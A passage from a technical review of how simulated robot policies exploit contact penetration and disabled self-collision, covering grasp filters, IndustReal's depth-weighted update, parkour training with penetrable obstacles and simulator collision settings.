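A depth limit removes planned poses in which the object is obviously entangled in the hand, which the holding test does not reliably reject. Zhong and colleagues ran several grasp generators on five datasets without filtering the results. The average maximum overlap ranged from about 10 to 51 millimetres, yet many poses passed the holding test in Isaac Gym. In one case, the average was 41 millimetres and 39% of the poses held the object against forces from all six directions, though the poses that passed may have been shallower than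 average.

The filter's depth limit applies only to the planned pose. The grip force comes from targets further inside the object, so a fingertip can sink deeper than the filter allows once it starts to press.

The holding test also depends heavily on friction. Shao and Xiao set the friction coefficient to 3, and DexGraspNet 2.0 set it to 0.2. To hold a 1-kilogram object between two opposing fingers, each finger would need to press with 1.6 newtons at a coefficient of 3 and 25 newtons at 0.2. Low friction makes the test stricter for ordinary grasps, but a grasp would still pass if a finger supported the object from inside, as in the block example.

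Success rates can change sharply between simulation setups. Shao and Xiao's method succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym, according to Abuelsamen. BiDexGrasp tested the same grasps in MuJoCo with lower friction and found that the success rate fell by half, with more than a centimetre of overlap. Since both the engine and the friction changed, the comparison doesn't show which caused the drop.

Some of these tests also start with the hand already around the object, so they do not check whether the fingers could have reached that position without passing through something. Du, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that prevents overlap. In *Intersection-free Robot Manipulation with Soft-Rigid Coupled Incremental Potential Contact*, they report that they still found overlapping grasps in DexGraspNet and repaired them.

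A strict limit can reject good grasps too. Recorded human grasps in GRAB, another motion dataset, overlap their objects by 3.25 millimetres on average, probably in part because the models used to record the fingers don't flatten against an object as real fingers do. A limit of 1 millimetre would exclude many grasps that people used.

### Does simulated depth predict real success?

Even within simulation, grasp success does not consistently rise or fall with overlap. Zhong and colleagues added terms to their generator one at a time and recorded how often its grasps resisted all six forces. A term that pushed the hand out of the object reduced the overlap from 27 to 15.8 millimetres and raised success from 38.9% to 46.6%. Adding a term that pulled the fingers towards the surface then increased the overlap to 21.5 millimetres, and success rose again, to 53.6%.

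Lee, Park and Cho (2026) compared seven grasp generators in *DextER*, which produces grasps from written instructions. The method with the least penetration succeeded 51.9% of the time. The most successful method reached 67.1% with more than twice as much penetration, but the one with the most penetration succeeded only 29.1% of the time. A deeper grasp may hold better because the fingers make proper contact or because the object is stuck, and success rates alone don't show which.

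Evidence from real robots is scarcer. Zhong and colleagues ran their generator on a real Shadow Hand and describe the grasps as stable, but they give no success rate. In Abuelsamen's survey, 89 of 113 papers include a test on a real robot, but none reports the penetration depth in its own policy's simulation, so none can relate that depth to real-world success.

The closest result found concerns errors in the robot's simulated motion. Lin and colleagues ranked several simulation models by how accurately they reproduced that motion, then tested a policy from each on real hardware. The policy from the best model grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the policy from the worst model grasped it in none. This suggests that modelling errors matter for grasping, but it does not isolate the effect of penetration.

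Abuelsamen proposes measuring the maximum and mean penetration depth over 100 simulated rollouts, and the share of frames in which the depth exceeds 2 millimetres. The code that measures depth should not be used in training, so that the policy cannot learn to satisfy the measure instead of gripping properly. He has not yet run this protocol and acknowledges that the 2-millimetre threshold is a convention.

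To test whether penetration depth is linked to real-world success, researchers could train one policy whose simulated fingers sink deeply into objects and another whose fingers do not, then compare them on hardware. By one calculation, detecting a 20-point difference in success would take about 57 matched pairs of trials. At one minute per trial, that is roughly two hours of robot time, excluding repairs. The surveyed papers most often report 10 real trials per condition.

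## Policies that push through objects

Overlap can strengthen a grasp, and it can also remove an obstacle in an assembly or climbing task. For example, a peg that is 1 millimetre out of line with its hole may sink into the rim and slide down as if the hole were wider, so the policy never has to learn to align it.

Some researchers have tried to keep policies from learning such shortcuts. Others let the robot pass through obstacles early in training so that it finds the goal sooner, then make the obstacles solid.

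### Why tight parts overlap in a fast simulator

*Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) brought simulation of closely fitting parts to PhysX and Isaac Gym. It reports that a standard 4-millimetre peg has only 0.104 millimetres of clearance in its hole. Its peg-in-hole test uses a time step of 16.7 milliseconds, so a peg drifting sideways at just over 6 millimetres per second would cross the whole clearance in one step.

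PhysX can detect a contact before the bodies touch, but the solver must then resolve many contacts at once. A small nut on its bolt produces about 16,000 contacts. Factory cuts them to about 300 by grouping contacts that lie close together and face the same way, then keeping those that are deepest or cover the most area. The simulator can then run 1,000 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time on one graphics processor. The previous best was a single pair at a twentieth of real time.

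This speed makes reinforcement learning practical, but some overlap remains. In the peg-in-hole test, the solver makes only four passes with penetration correction. Factory also creates only one contact per surface triangle, which Narang and colleagues acknowledge allows penetration on large flat surfaces. Preventing overlap altogether requires far more computation. One intersection-free solver took 3.5 seconds to simulate 10 milliseconds of a frictionless nut and bolt.

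The Factory paper says simulator developers commonly find that learning agents "reveal and exploit any inaccuracies or instabilities" to maximise their reward, but it gives no specific case. It then treats the successful training of its own agents as qualitative evidence that the simulator is robust.

That inference is weak on its own, because a policy that exploited the simulator would also be counted as successful. A nut counted as tightened once it was less than one thread from the base of the bolt, however it got there. Two other observations support the team's conclusion better. The contact forces at the robot's fingertips were in the middle of the range that people produce when they turn nuts with a wrench, and many training runs failed because the nut jammed, tilted or slipped in the gripper, as real nuts do.

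### IndustReal's depth check

A year later, an overlapping group of researchers built a direct countermeasure in *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). They trained a robot arm in Factory to insert pegs and mount gears, then ran the policies on a real arm. The pegs were 8 to 16 millimetres wide, with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. The simulator ran at 120 steps per second, the highest rate they considered practical.

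Tang and colleagues regard some overlap as unavoidable in simulations of this kind, especially at real-time speed, and warn that an agent can exploit it. Their remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, leaves the physics unchanged and alters what the policy learns from each episode:

1. The software samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It works out where those points lie relative to the part with the hole, and how deep any of them are inside its material.
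3. It takes the largest depth as the episode's overlap.
4. If the overlap exceeds 1 millimetre, the learning algorithm ignores the episode's return (its total reward).
5. Otherwise, the algorithm multiplies the return by a weight:

weight = 1 − tanh(depth / scale)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the weight falls from 1 towards 0 as the overlap deepens. With a scale of 1 millimetre, for example, an episode would keep 90% of its return at an overlap of 0.1 millimetres, 54% at 0.5 and 24% at 1. (One table in the paper defines the depth in this formula as a mean, although the main text uses the maximum.)

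Scaling down the return discourages overlap only if the return is positive, because shrinking a negative return increases it. IndustReal's main reward is the negative logarithm of a measure of the peg's distance from its final position. This reward is positive as long as the distance is less than one unit of length.

The 1-millimetre limit is about twice the clearance for these parts, so a peg could cut well into the wall of the hole during insertion and the episode would still count. Only the weight discourages overlaps below the limit.

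The team trained policies with four versions of the update to find out which part of the method mattered. They tested each version in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. All four used the same reward and curriculum, a training schedule that starts with easier cases.

| Version | Episodes deeper than 1 mm | Other episodes | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full return | Full return | Below 40% |
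| Filter only | Ignored | Full return | Below 40% |
| Weight only | Reduced return | Reduced return | Below 40% |
| Filter and weight | Ignored | Reduced return | 84.9% to 87.6% |

The results are ranges because the team calculated success at several limits on overlap depth. The strictest limit allowed only insertions with less than 0.5 millimetres of overlap, and the loosest allowed all of them.

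### Better learning or less exploitation?

The baseline policy stayed below 40% even when every insertion counted, so its main problem was that it usually failed to insert the peg at all. A policy that had learned to push pegs through the walls should have scored well on that measure and much worse when only insertions with shallow overlap counted. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the combined update helps a policy learn, but it is not an example of a policy that succeeded by exploiting overlap.

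Some of the baseline's successes may still have depended on overlap. The paper's text gives only the 40% ceiling, which would fit a policy that scored 35% with deep insertions included and 10% without them. A histogram from a typical training episode shows that overlaps occurred, but not whether they became deeper or more frequent during training, which would be a clearer sign of exploitation.

The result for the combined version depends on how the team calculated the percentages. In one place they write that they counted only successes below the depth limit. In that case, about 97% of the policy's insertions stayed under 0.5 millimetres, since 84.9 is 97% of 87.6. Elsewhere they describe the 84.9% as the success rate among episodes below the limit, which would not measure how common deep episodes were.

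It is also unclear why the filter and the weight worked only together. One possible explanation is that the filter keeps the policy from learning deep overlaps but does not train it to avoid them, because ignored episodes have no effect on the policy. The weight does train it to avoid them, because the shallower of two otherwise equal episodes receives more reward. On its own, however, the weight still lets very deep episodes influence training. The team did not test this explanation.

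On the real robot, the complete system inserted parts in 100 of 120 trials. In a second experiment, where the robot also had to find and pick up the parts, it succeeded in 107 of 120. None of these trials compared policies trained with and without the depth check. The only new component that the team switched on and off on hardware was the one that adds up the policy's commands over time to reduce positioning errors.

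Such a comparison would also have been hard to interpret, because a baseline that inserts fewer than 40% of pegs in simulation would probably do badly on a real robot whether or not it exploited overlap. A fairer test would compare two policies that succeed equally often in simulation but with different depths of overlap.

The real robot's behaviour suggests that the final policy did not depend heavily on passing through material. When the robot missed the hole, it searched across the surrounding surface. Most of the incomplete insertions came from wedging, in which a tilted peg gets stuck between the walls of the hole. The team hopes to reduce these failures with touch sensors and a more accurate simulation of friction.

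### Hide-and-seek and a shortcut without overlap

Another experiment shows how late in training a shortcut can appear. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents could grab boxes and ramps, move them and lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

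The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could act. After 380 million episodes, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing. They had expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy.

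Box surfing worked because the environment let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could grab it and move, taking the box with it. A real person could not do this without something to push against. The seekers exploited an unrealistic movement rule rather than an error in contact, so box surfing is not a contact exploit in the sense used here.

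In Baker and colleagues' account of the ramp defence, the hiders only move the ramps to the edge and lock them. People often cite the experiment for a different behaviour, in which hiders forced ramps out through the walls, but none of the six stages of strategy in the paper requires it. That behaviour would be a contact exploit, and MuJoCo's soft contacts could in principle allow it if an agent pushed hard enough.

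### Parkour with penetrable obstacles

Solid obstacles can prevent a policy from learning at all. A four-legged robot that has never climbed will run into a high step and stop, and small changes to its movements will gain it nothing. *Robot Parkour Learning* (Zhuang, Fu et al., 2023) therefore lets robots pass through obstacles in the first stage of training. The idea comes from direct collocation, a motion-planning method in which the optimiser can treat the laws of physics as soft constraints.

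The robots trained in Isaac Gym on four skills with obstacles: climbing onto a step, leaping over a gap, crawling under a barrier and tilting to squeeze through a slit. The reward favoured moving forwards at a set speed with little energy. To discourage penetration, the software tracked sample points inside the robot's body and subtracted this amount at every time step:

penalty = (a × n + b × D) × v

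Here n is the number of points inside the obstacle, D is the sum of their depths, v is the robot's forward speed, and a and b are constants. The points were densest around the hips and shoulders, which contain the motors.

The formula multiplies the penalty by speed so that the total for crossing an obstacle is the same however fast the robot moves. If the penalty were a fixed amount per decision, a robot making 50 decisions a second would be penalised 40 times while crossing a 0.8-metre obstacle at 1 metre per second, but only 10 times at 4 metres per second, so it could reduce its total penalty by sprinting. Zhuang and colleagues present this as a precaution and do not report a robot that had learned to sprint through obstacles.

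During this stage, obstacles became harder for robots that penetrated little and easier for those that penetrated a lot. The height of a climbing step, for example, ranged from 20 to 45 centimetres. The obstacles stayed fully penetrable until the robots had almost stopped improving. The researchers then made the obstacles solid all at once, removed the penalty and continued training. The first stage took 12 hours on one graphics card and the second took 6.

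To measure the benefit, the team also trained policies with solid obstacles from the start. All results below come from simulation with solid obstacles, so no policy could score by penetrating them. The first two columns show separate policies for each skill, given exact information about the obstacle. The last column shows the single policy that was trained to imitate those specialists and ran on the real robot with a camera.

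| Skill | Solid from the start | Penetrable first | Single camera-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| Leaping | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Crawling | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Tilting | 86% | 100% | 73% |

Robots needed penetrable obstacles to learn climbing and leaping, but the obstacles made little difference to crawling. A rival method that gave robots a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations also failed to teach them either skill, which supports the team's view that the difficulty was exploration.

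The real robot climbed a 40-centimetre step and leapt a 60-centimetre gap, each in eight of ten trials. A real robot cannot pass through obstacles, so the second stage evidently removed any serious dependence on penetration. But the team did not test policies that had skipped that stage, so we don't know how much the policies depended on penetration after the first stage, or how much of the six hours of further training they needed.

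*PIE* (2024), a later study of robot parkour, raises a different objection. It argues that the information given to these policies in training is closely tied to the geometry of the simulated obstacles, which makes it hard to train them for terrain that geometry alone cannot describe.

### A table that the robot can reach through

Zhuang and colleagues credit *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (Zhou and Held, 2022) with inspiring their use of penetration. Zhou and Held trained a robot arm to pick up a wide, flat object by its side. The table initially blocked the desired grasp, so the robot first had to tip the object up against a wall. An imaginary gripper marked the desired grasp, and the reward included a penalty for every part of it that lay below the table top. Without this penalty, the real gripper more often moved close to the blocked position and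 stayed there.

*Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot itself pass through the table. In one task, a box of 15 by 10 by 6 centimetres lay flat and the gripper could open only 8 centimetres, so the robot had to push the box to the edge of the table and grip it across its 6-centimetre thickness. The reward came from a standard lifting task and had no term for pushing. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the gripper moved to the middle of the box and stayed there.

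Mao and colleagues trained the policy in Isaac Gym in three stages:

1. The robot's arm could pass through the table, while the box still rested on it. A second, invisible table 30 centimetres lower stopped the arm. It rose by 10 centimetres each time the policy's success rate passed 70%, until it reached the height of the real one. Without this limit, the robot might have learned to lift the box with its arm instead of the gripper.
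2. The table was solid, but the policy could also apply a horizontal force directly to the box. The force worked only if the gripper was close enough to the box and moving at a similar velocity. Each time the success rate passed 70%, the software tightened both limits by 10%.
3. The policy trained without either form of help.

When the table became solid again, the robot often still tried to reach through it. This is the clearest reported case among these studies of a policy that kept depending on penetration after the simulator had stopped allowing it. The researchers had deliberately let the robot pass through the table, so the result is not evidence of what policies do with accidental overlap.

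The team tested the stages separately on a harder task, picking up scissors from a table with a robot hand. With all the stages, the policy quickly reached a high reward. It learned more slowly and reached a lower reward without the first stage, and never learned the task without the second. Training with a penetrable table was therefore not enough by itself in this task, and the artificial force contributed more. As in the parkour study, the team did not test a version without the final stage, so the results don't show what it adds.

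Mao and colleagues also ran the box task on a real arm, to show that the policy did not depend on shortcuts in the simulator. The robot replayed movements recorded in simulation because its cameras could not track the box reliably. The replays show that the movements are physically possible without the arm entering the table, but not how the policy would react if a real box slipped. The paper gives no success rate.

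### Why a policy may keep relying on a relaxation

A learning algorithm changes a behaviour only if another behaviour earns more reward. If the simulator still allows some overlap between objects at the end of training, any behaviour that stays within that limit earns full reward.

Suppose a peg has 0.25 millimetres of room on each side, and the simulated walls give way by 1 millimetre under the force the robot can apply. The peg will go in even if it is 1.25 millimetres off centre. A policy that always gets within 1 millimetre would succeed every time in simulation, so rewarding success would not train it to be more accurate. On a real robot, it would fail whenever it was more than 0.25 millimetres off, unless the gripper or the parts gave way enough to guide the peg in.

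Policies can also exploit penetration when the penalty for it is small compared with the reward for progress. In the parkour study, a climbing robot that stood still in front of a step lost 1 unit of reward per time step for each metre per second of target speed. A robot that walked through the step at the target speed lost 0.01 units for each sampled point inside it, again per metre per second. Leaving aside depth and energy use, walking through was better than stopping until about 100 points were inside the step. For crawling, where the penalty was six times larger, the threshold was about 17 points. Penetration earned less reward than a clean climb, but only the solid obstacles in the second stage prevented it.

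The size of the last step in a curriculum matters too. In Mao and colleagues' task, the arm could still reach 10 centimetres below the table's surface just before the table became solid. That was probably enough to slide a finger under the box, so the policy could earn its reward without learning to push the box to the edge. The next step removed all 10 centimetres. The artificial force may have had the same problem. Just before the final stage removed it, the force still worked with the gripper 60 centimetres from the box, if its limits were in metres.

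By then, a policy may have stopped exploring widely. Reinforcement learning usually explores through small random variations on the current behaviour. If a gripper is pressing down on a solid table, pressing slightly harder or further left does not lift the box. Pushing the box to the edge and gripping it from the side is a different sequence of actions, so small variations are unlikely to find it. Mao and colleagues argue that earlier methods coped better with the return to solid contact because their rewards penalised penetration throughout. A parkour robot that has learned to minimise penetration is already doing something close to climbing.

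MuJoCo users can stiffen contacts gradually with the contact override, a setting that replaces the softness of every contact in the scene at once. In the earlier example of a robot link pressed against a wall, the overlap would be 50 mm with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, 12.5 mm at 0.05 seconds and 2 mm at the default of 0.02 seconds. A user who stops at the default still has an overlap about four times the clearance of IndustReal's pegs.

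### Relaxing only the gradient

DiffMJX, Paulus and colleagues' modified version of MuJoCo's MJX, avoids the need for tightening. It is meant for methods that use gradients, which describe how a small change in an action would change the outcome. Contact is a problem for these methods. If a billiard ball is going to miss another by a centimetre, a slightly different shot will also miss, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show where to aim.

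Contact forces that act before two bodies touch would supply that hint. But if they affected the simulated motion, a four-legged robot would hover above the floor as if standing on soft foam. DiffMJX therefore simulates the motion with ordinary contacts and uses the forces that act before contact only to calculate the gradient. The simulator must compute the forward motion twice, but it computes the gradient, which takes most of the time, only once.

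The researchers tested the idea by planning movements for simulated muscle-driven arms and hands. The planner repeatedly simulated 256 steps ahead, improved the plan 32 times using gradients, and carried out the first 16 steps.

- In one task, a racket had to deflect a ball towards a hand, which then had to catch it. The ball initially missed both, so planning without distant forces could not solve the task. With them, it succeeded. A planner that tried up to 1,024 random variations came close.
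- In another, a hand had to turn a cube on a table while keeping it in place. Without distant forces the hand turned the cube fairly well but let it drift away.
- When a hand already held the objects, distant forces made little difference, because gravity kept producing contact anyway.

Distant forces also helped to estimate the size of a real 10-centimetre cube from 550 recorded throws. Starting from a guess of 6 or 14 centimetres, the estimate converged with distant forces but stalled or improved very slowly with the ordinary version.

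These forces never move anything in the simulation used for scoring, so a plan cannot depend on them as Mao and colleagues' policy depended on the penetrable table. They can still point the planner in a wrong direction, because they represent contacts that may not happen. The planner guards against bad steps by keeping the best-scoring of its 32 attempts.

The ordinary contacts in DiffMJX are still MuJoCo's soft ones, so a plan can gain from pressing one body into another unless the user makes those contacts stiff. The planning tests were all in simulation, so they do not show whether the movements would work on a real robot.

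## Self-collision switched off and simplified collision shapes

The researchers described in the previous section let robots pass through obstacles for part of training, then made the obstacles solid. Developers also switch off self-collision, which lets parts of a robot pass through one another. They usually do this for convenience, and often for the whole of training.

### What a policy gains from an ignored contact

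An ignored contact removes an obstacle without any solver error, so the policy doesn't need to press hard, move fast or time its movements well. What it gains depends on the part of the body:

- Arms and legs can take shorter paths. A hand moving from one side of a round torso 30 centimetres wide to the other travels 30 centimetres through it, but about 47 around it. A swinging leg can likewise go through the other leg instead of around it.
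- The feet can be closer together. If each foot is 10 centimetres wide, the centre lines of two real feet must be at least 10 centimetres apart as one passes the other. Simulated feet that ignore each other can follow a single line, so the body hardly has to shift its weight from side to side.
- Fingers can reach impossible positions. Two of them can press on the same spot, or one can reach through another to turn an object.

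The engine reports no contact depth for pairs of bodies it ignores, and penalties based on contact can fail too. LeggedGym-Ex, for example, lets users penalise contact on chosen parts of the robot or end an episode when those parts touch something. With self-collision off, neither measure would trigger if the robot's thighs passed through each other.

Switching self-collision on creates opportunities of its own. Sims's jumpers, described earlier, launched themselves by knocking two of their own body parts together.

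### Why developers switch it off

Self-collision is most often switched off because neighbouring collision shapes overlap at the joints. Simplified shapes for a robot's forearm and upper arm, for example, often intersect at the elbow. The joint then holds the parts together while the contact solver pushes them apart. NVIDIA's *Robot Self-Collision Detector*, the manual for a tool that finds such overlaps, warns that the unwanted forces destabilise the robot. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum tested an imported arm and found that every pair of adjacent links overlapped (*How to detect self collision in articulation like robotic arm?*).

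NVIDIA's tool lists pairs of overlapping collision shapes, and the user can tell the engine to ignore them. This is harmless for two segments of the same finger, because the joint keeps them in place anyway. But the tool checks only the robot's current pose, while the engine ignores the chosen pairs in every pose. If a thumb's collision shape slightly overlaps the palm at the start and the user tells the engine to ignore that pair, the thumb can later pass through the palm. NVIDIA mentions correcting the shapes or changing the starting pose as alternatives.

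Hands cause particular trouble because they have many small parts close together. In another forum thread, *How to fix the URDF error?*, a user traced an unstable simulation to the robot's fingers. A later reply recommended switching off self-collision for parts such as fingers and updating to Isaac Sim 4.5, which fixed some self-collision problems with imported robots.

Saving computation is another reason. A robot with 30 links has 435 possible pairs of links, so 4,096 simulated copies have about 1.8 million. Engines can rule out most of them with a quick distance test, but fingers are often too close to each other for that, and so are thighs. LeggedGym-Ex warns that allowing more collision pairs in Genesis, one of the simulators it supports, uses more memory and slows the simulation.

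The same problem is larger in motion planners that model robots in more detail. NVIDIA's planner cuRobo represents each link with 20 or more spheres and compares the spheres of different links, according to its documentation page *Robot Self-Collision*. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) reports that cuRobo's successor has 818 pairs to check for a single robot arm and about 162,000 for a humanoid.

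Two further reasons, fragile training and ambiguous contact readings, come from studies of simulated hands described below.

### Settings and defaults

The defaults differ between tools, and similarly named settings can have opposite meanings. Setting self_collisions to 0 in LeggedGym-Ex switches self-collision on, while setting self_collision to False in Isaac Lab switches it off.

| Software | Default | How to change it |
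|---|---|---|
| LeggedGym-Ex | On | Set self_collisions to 1 |
| Isaac Lab, importing a robot | Off | Set self_collision to True |
| Isaac Lab, loading a converted robot | Whatever the robot's file specifies | Set enabled_self_collisions |
| MuJoCo | On, except between a body and its parent | Change contype and conaffinity |
| PyBullet, loading a URDF file | Off | Pass the flag URDF_USE_SELF_COLLISION |

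Isaac Lab turns self-collision off by default when it imports a robot, both from the common URDF format (*Source code for isaaclab.sim.converters.urdf_converter_cfg*) and from MuJoCo models (*Source code for isaaclab.sim.converters.mjcf_converter_cfg*). The self-collision setting for loading a robot is empty by default, and empty values change nothing (*Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg*). A robot imported with the default therefore keeps ignoring contacts between its own parts until a user notices and turns self-collision on.

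LeggedGym-Ex's unusual numbering comes from Isaac Gym, which gives each shape a filter number. The simulator ignores contact between two shapes if their filters, written in binary, both have a 1 in the same place. Giving every part of the robot a filter of 1 therefore switches off all contact between the parts, while a filter of 0 switches off none.

In MuJoCo, a matching 1 has the opposite effect and allows contact. Each shape has two binary numbers, contype and conaffinity, which both default to 1. In *Respect collision filtering from the contype & conaffinity algorithm*, a feature request on GitHub, the developer andrewkaufman gives the rule. Shapes on the same body, or on a body and its parent, never collide. Any other two shapes can collide if

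(contype1 & conaffinity2) || (contype2 & conaffinity1)

is not zero. Here & keeps the places where both numbers have a 1, and || means "or". Suppose the floor keeps the default values, but every part of the robot has a contype of 0 and a conaffinity of 1. Two parts of the robot then give zero and ignore each other, while the robot and the floor still collide. MuJoCo also has a flag, filterparent, that users can disable to restore contact between a body and its parent.

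USD, the file format that Isaac Lab uses for robots, has no such rule, so users must specify which pairs of parts to ignore. Converting a MuJoCo model to USD can therefore change which of the robot's parts collide.

A model file can also limit contact to listed pairs of parts. In *Shadow Hand model self collisions*, users asked why parts of a simulated hand passed through each other in one of NVIDIA's training examples. A reply explained that only the pairs named in the model's file can collide. Missing collisions may go unnoticed until the robot moves in a new way. In *How to enforce self-collisions with Franka?*, a user noticed that a robot arm in an Isaac Gym example could pass through itself after they changed the hand's target from 10 to 50 centimetres behind its starting point.

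### Fingers that pass through fingers

Zhang, Clegg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Transfer In-Hand Manipulations Using a Greedy Shape Curriculum*, trained a simulated human hand in MuJoCo to turn objects by imitating recorded movements. They then adapted the movements to more complicated objects. To get from a cube to a teapot, for example, they created four intermediate shapes and repeatedly trained on whichever shape looked most promising.

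The researchers simulated contact between the hand and the object but not between parts of the hand. With self-collision on, the simulation became so fragile that episodes kept ending early, and the researchers could hardly train a successful policy for the target shapes. An episode ended when the object was more than 10 centimetres or 60 degrees away from its recorded position.

Their contact settings may have contributed. They had reduced MuJoCo's time constant from 20 to 5 milliseconds to stop fingers from sinking into the object. This change makes contacts 16 times stiffer under the earlier formula. They acknowledge that stiff contacts made the simulator less stable, and collisions between fingers would have added many more stiff contacts. They don't report trying softer contacts only between fingers.

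With self-collision off, training succeeded, but fingers sometimes overlapped. The reward did little to prevent this because the terms for the object's position and rotation had 8 of the total weight of 8.2, while the terms for matching the recorded hand had only 0.2. A policy that crossed two fingers to keep the object on course would lose very little reward.

To remove the overlap, Zhang and colleagues trained each finished policy further with self-collision on. This often made the movements more realistic, and in the example they show, the overlap disappeared. They warn that the extra training is not guaranteed to remove all overlap, and they do not report how often or how deeply the fingers intersected before or after it. As in the parkour study, a policy that had already learned the task could still perform it under a restriction that had prevented learning from scratch.

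Where the repair worked, it suggests that the tasks did not require overlapping fingers, but it does not show whether the original policies depended on them. Replaying those policies with self-collision on, before any further training, would have helped to show this. If they had dropped the object, the overlap would probably have been an exploit in the sense used here, whereas success would have shown it to be a harmless flaw in the animation.

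Berndt, Xie and colleagues (2026) switched off self-collision in *PiHand* for a different reason. They trained pairs of simulated hands in Isaac Gym to handle objects, with a reward that depended partly on whether each part of the hand touched something when the recorded human hand did. The simulator gave them only the total contact force on each part, not what was touching it. With self-collision on, a fingertip pressing on the thumb would have looked the same as one pressing on a cup.

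Leaving self-collision on could have created another loophole. The reward penalised missing contacts but not extra ones, so a policy might have been rewarded for holding the object when it was only pressing the hand's fingers together. The researchers do not report seeing this, but they say they had to make sure that the contact forces did not come from the hand touching itself.

A geometric check replaced the missing contact. It treats each finger as a cylinder 1 centimetre in diameter and ends the episode if the hand penetrates itself. The main reward terms are always positive, so when an episode ends early, the policy misses the reward it could have received in the remaining steps.

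The check takes little computation and does not disturb the physics, but it allows some overlap that real contact would prevent. Two fingers that are each 16 millimetres wide touch when their centre lines are 16 millimetres apart. The cylinders touch only at 10 millimetres, so the fingers can overlap by up to 6 millimetres without ending the episode. The narrow cylinders presumably let fingers rest against each other, as they often do in a natural grasp. Berndt and colleagues do not report how much overlap remained.

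### Legs that must not cross

Legged robots can damage themselves if a policy ignores self-collision. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity*, Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021) trained SpaceBok, a 22-kilogram four-legged robot, to turn in mid-air and land on its feet. With nothing to push against, the robot turns its body by swinging its legs in the opposite direction. Legs that could pass through one another would have more room to swing and could turn the body faster, so this task strongly rewards ignoring self-collision.

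The researchers kept self-collision on in MuJoCo and ended the episode with a large penalty whenever the legs collided. They also put an invisible sphere around each foot, which made the feet effectively larger and forced the policy to keep them further apart. The spheres could collide with the legs and with each other, but not with the robot's body or the ground, so the robot could still land normally.

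The resulting policies controlled the real robot on a test stand at the European Space Agency, where it floated almost without friction over a flat floor. Rudin and colleagues say the spheres made the robot's motion safer, but they did not test a policy trained without them. Such a margin also rules out some movements that the real legs could make safely.

A margin is useful because real legs do not follow commands exactly. Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, trained a walking policy for HRP-5P, a 105-kilogram humanoid. On the real robot, the feet tended to strike each other as the swinging leg landed. This happened because the motors did not produce the torques the policy requested and the leg missed its intended path, not because the simulator had ignored a contact.

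The researchers trained another policy with episodes that ended if the feet came within 20 centimetres of each other. This stopped the feet from colliding but didn't correct the motor error behind the collisions. Motor control also became unstable during some movements, and a joint made an audible noise. The collisions and the noise disappeared when the team simulated the motor errors in training and let the policy sense the motor currents.

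### Reference motions that require overlap

A policy can also learn to aim for overlap because its training data contains overlapping poses. Humanoid robots often learn by imitating recorded human movements, which software first adapts to the robot's proportions. If the software doesn't check for collisions, the adapted motion may put one arm inside the other or a hand below the floor. The policy then receives more reward as it gets closer to that impossible pose.

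Sundaralingam and colleagues measured this effect on the Unitree G1 humanoid. They adapted more than 70,000 frames of human motion to the robot with several methods and checked the adapted motions for violations of joint-limit, self-collision and ground-contact constraints. They then trained policies in MuJoCo Warp on two of the motions, 20 seconds of running and 30 seconds of crawling, with five random seeds for each method. The errors below are average distances between the robot's joints and their target positions.

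| Method | Constraints met | Running error | Crawling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMR, no collision checks | 40.6% | 138.9 mm | 178.0 ± 58.3 mm |
| mink, collision checks on | 54.5% | 149.2 mm | 156.7 ± 9.5 mm |
| PyRoki | 61.2% | 185.8 mm | about 169 mm |
| cuRoboV2 | 89.5% | 139.6 mm | 151.4 ± 4.5 mm |

(The crawling figure for PyRoki follows from its reported average over both motions.)

Collision checks did not help with running, in which the limbs rarely come close to each other. For crawling, in which the hands have to cross, they made the policies much more consistent across seeds. Without them, some seeds produced a reasonable policy, while others produced one that tumbled or collapsed. The researchers explain that imitating impossible poses pushed the policies towards states in which the robot hit itself or entered the ground, which caused episodes to restart. Whether a policy avoided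 the worst of these states depended on the seed.

The comparison between GMR and mink is the most informative because GMR uses mink's solver by default. Switching on the collision checks reduced the spread between seeds by a factor of six. The difference in average error is less certain because there were only five seeds and their results varied widely. The checks also covered the ground, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from checking for self-collision alone.

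The overall percentage of valid motion poorly predicted how well a policy would run. GMR had the lowest percentage but the smallest running error, while PyRoki met more of the constraints but produced running policies that kept falling. Performance presumably depended on whether the particular movement contained serious violations.

During training, the crawling policies from GMR, mink and cuRoboV2 earned similar rewards (60%, 58% and 60% of the maximum) and had similar average episode lengths. The difference appeared only when the researchers evaluated the finished policies. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers were evaluating their own software, although they did not tune any of the methods for the comparison.

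The impossible poses made the task harder for these policies, so they were not exploiting the simulator. With self-collision off, the same data could be more misleading, because a policy could pass one arm through the other exactly as the reference motion required, receive the full reward, and show no instability in training. The problem would first appear on the real robot, when the arms hit each other.

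### Shapes that do not match the robot

Even with self-collision on, a simulator can compute only the contacts that its collision shapes allow. By default, Isaac Lab replaces each part of an imported robot with its convex hull, the shape of plastic wrap stretched tightly around it. The hull fills every hollow, so a hook-shaped hand becomes a solid lump that can't hook over anything, and a curved shin gains material on its inner side. The extra material also makes neighbouring parts more likely to overlap, which gives developers another reason to switch self-collision off.

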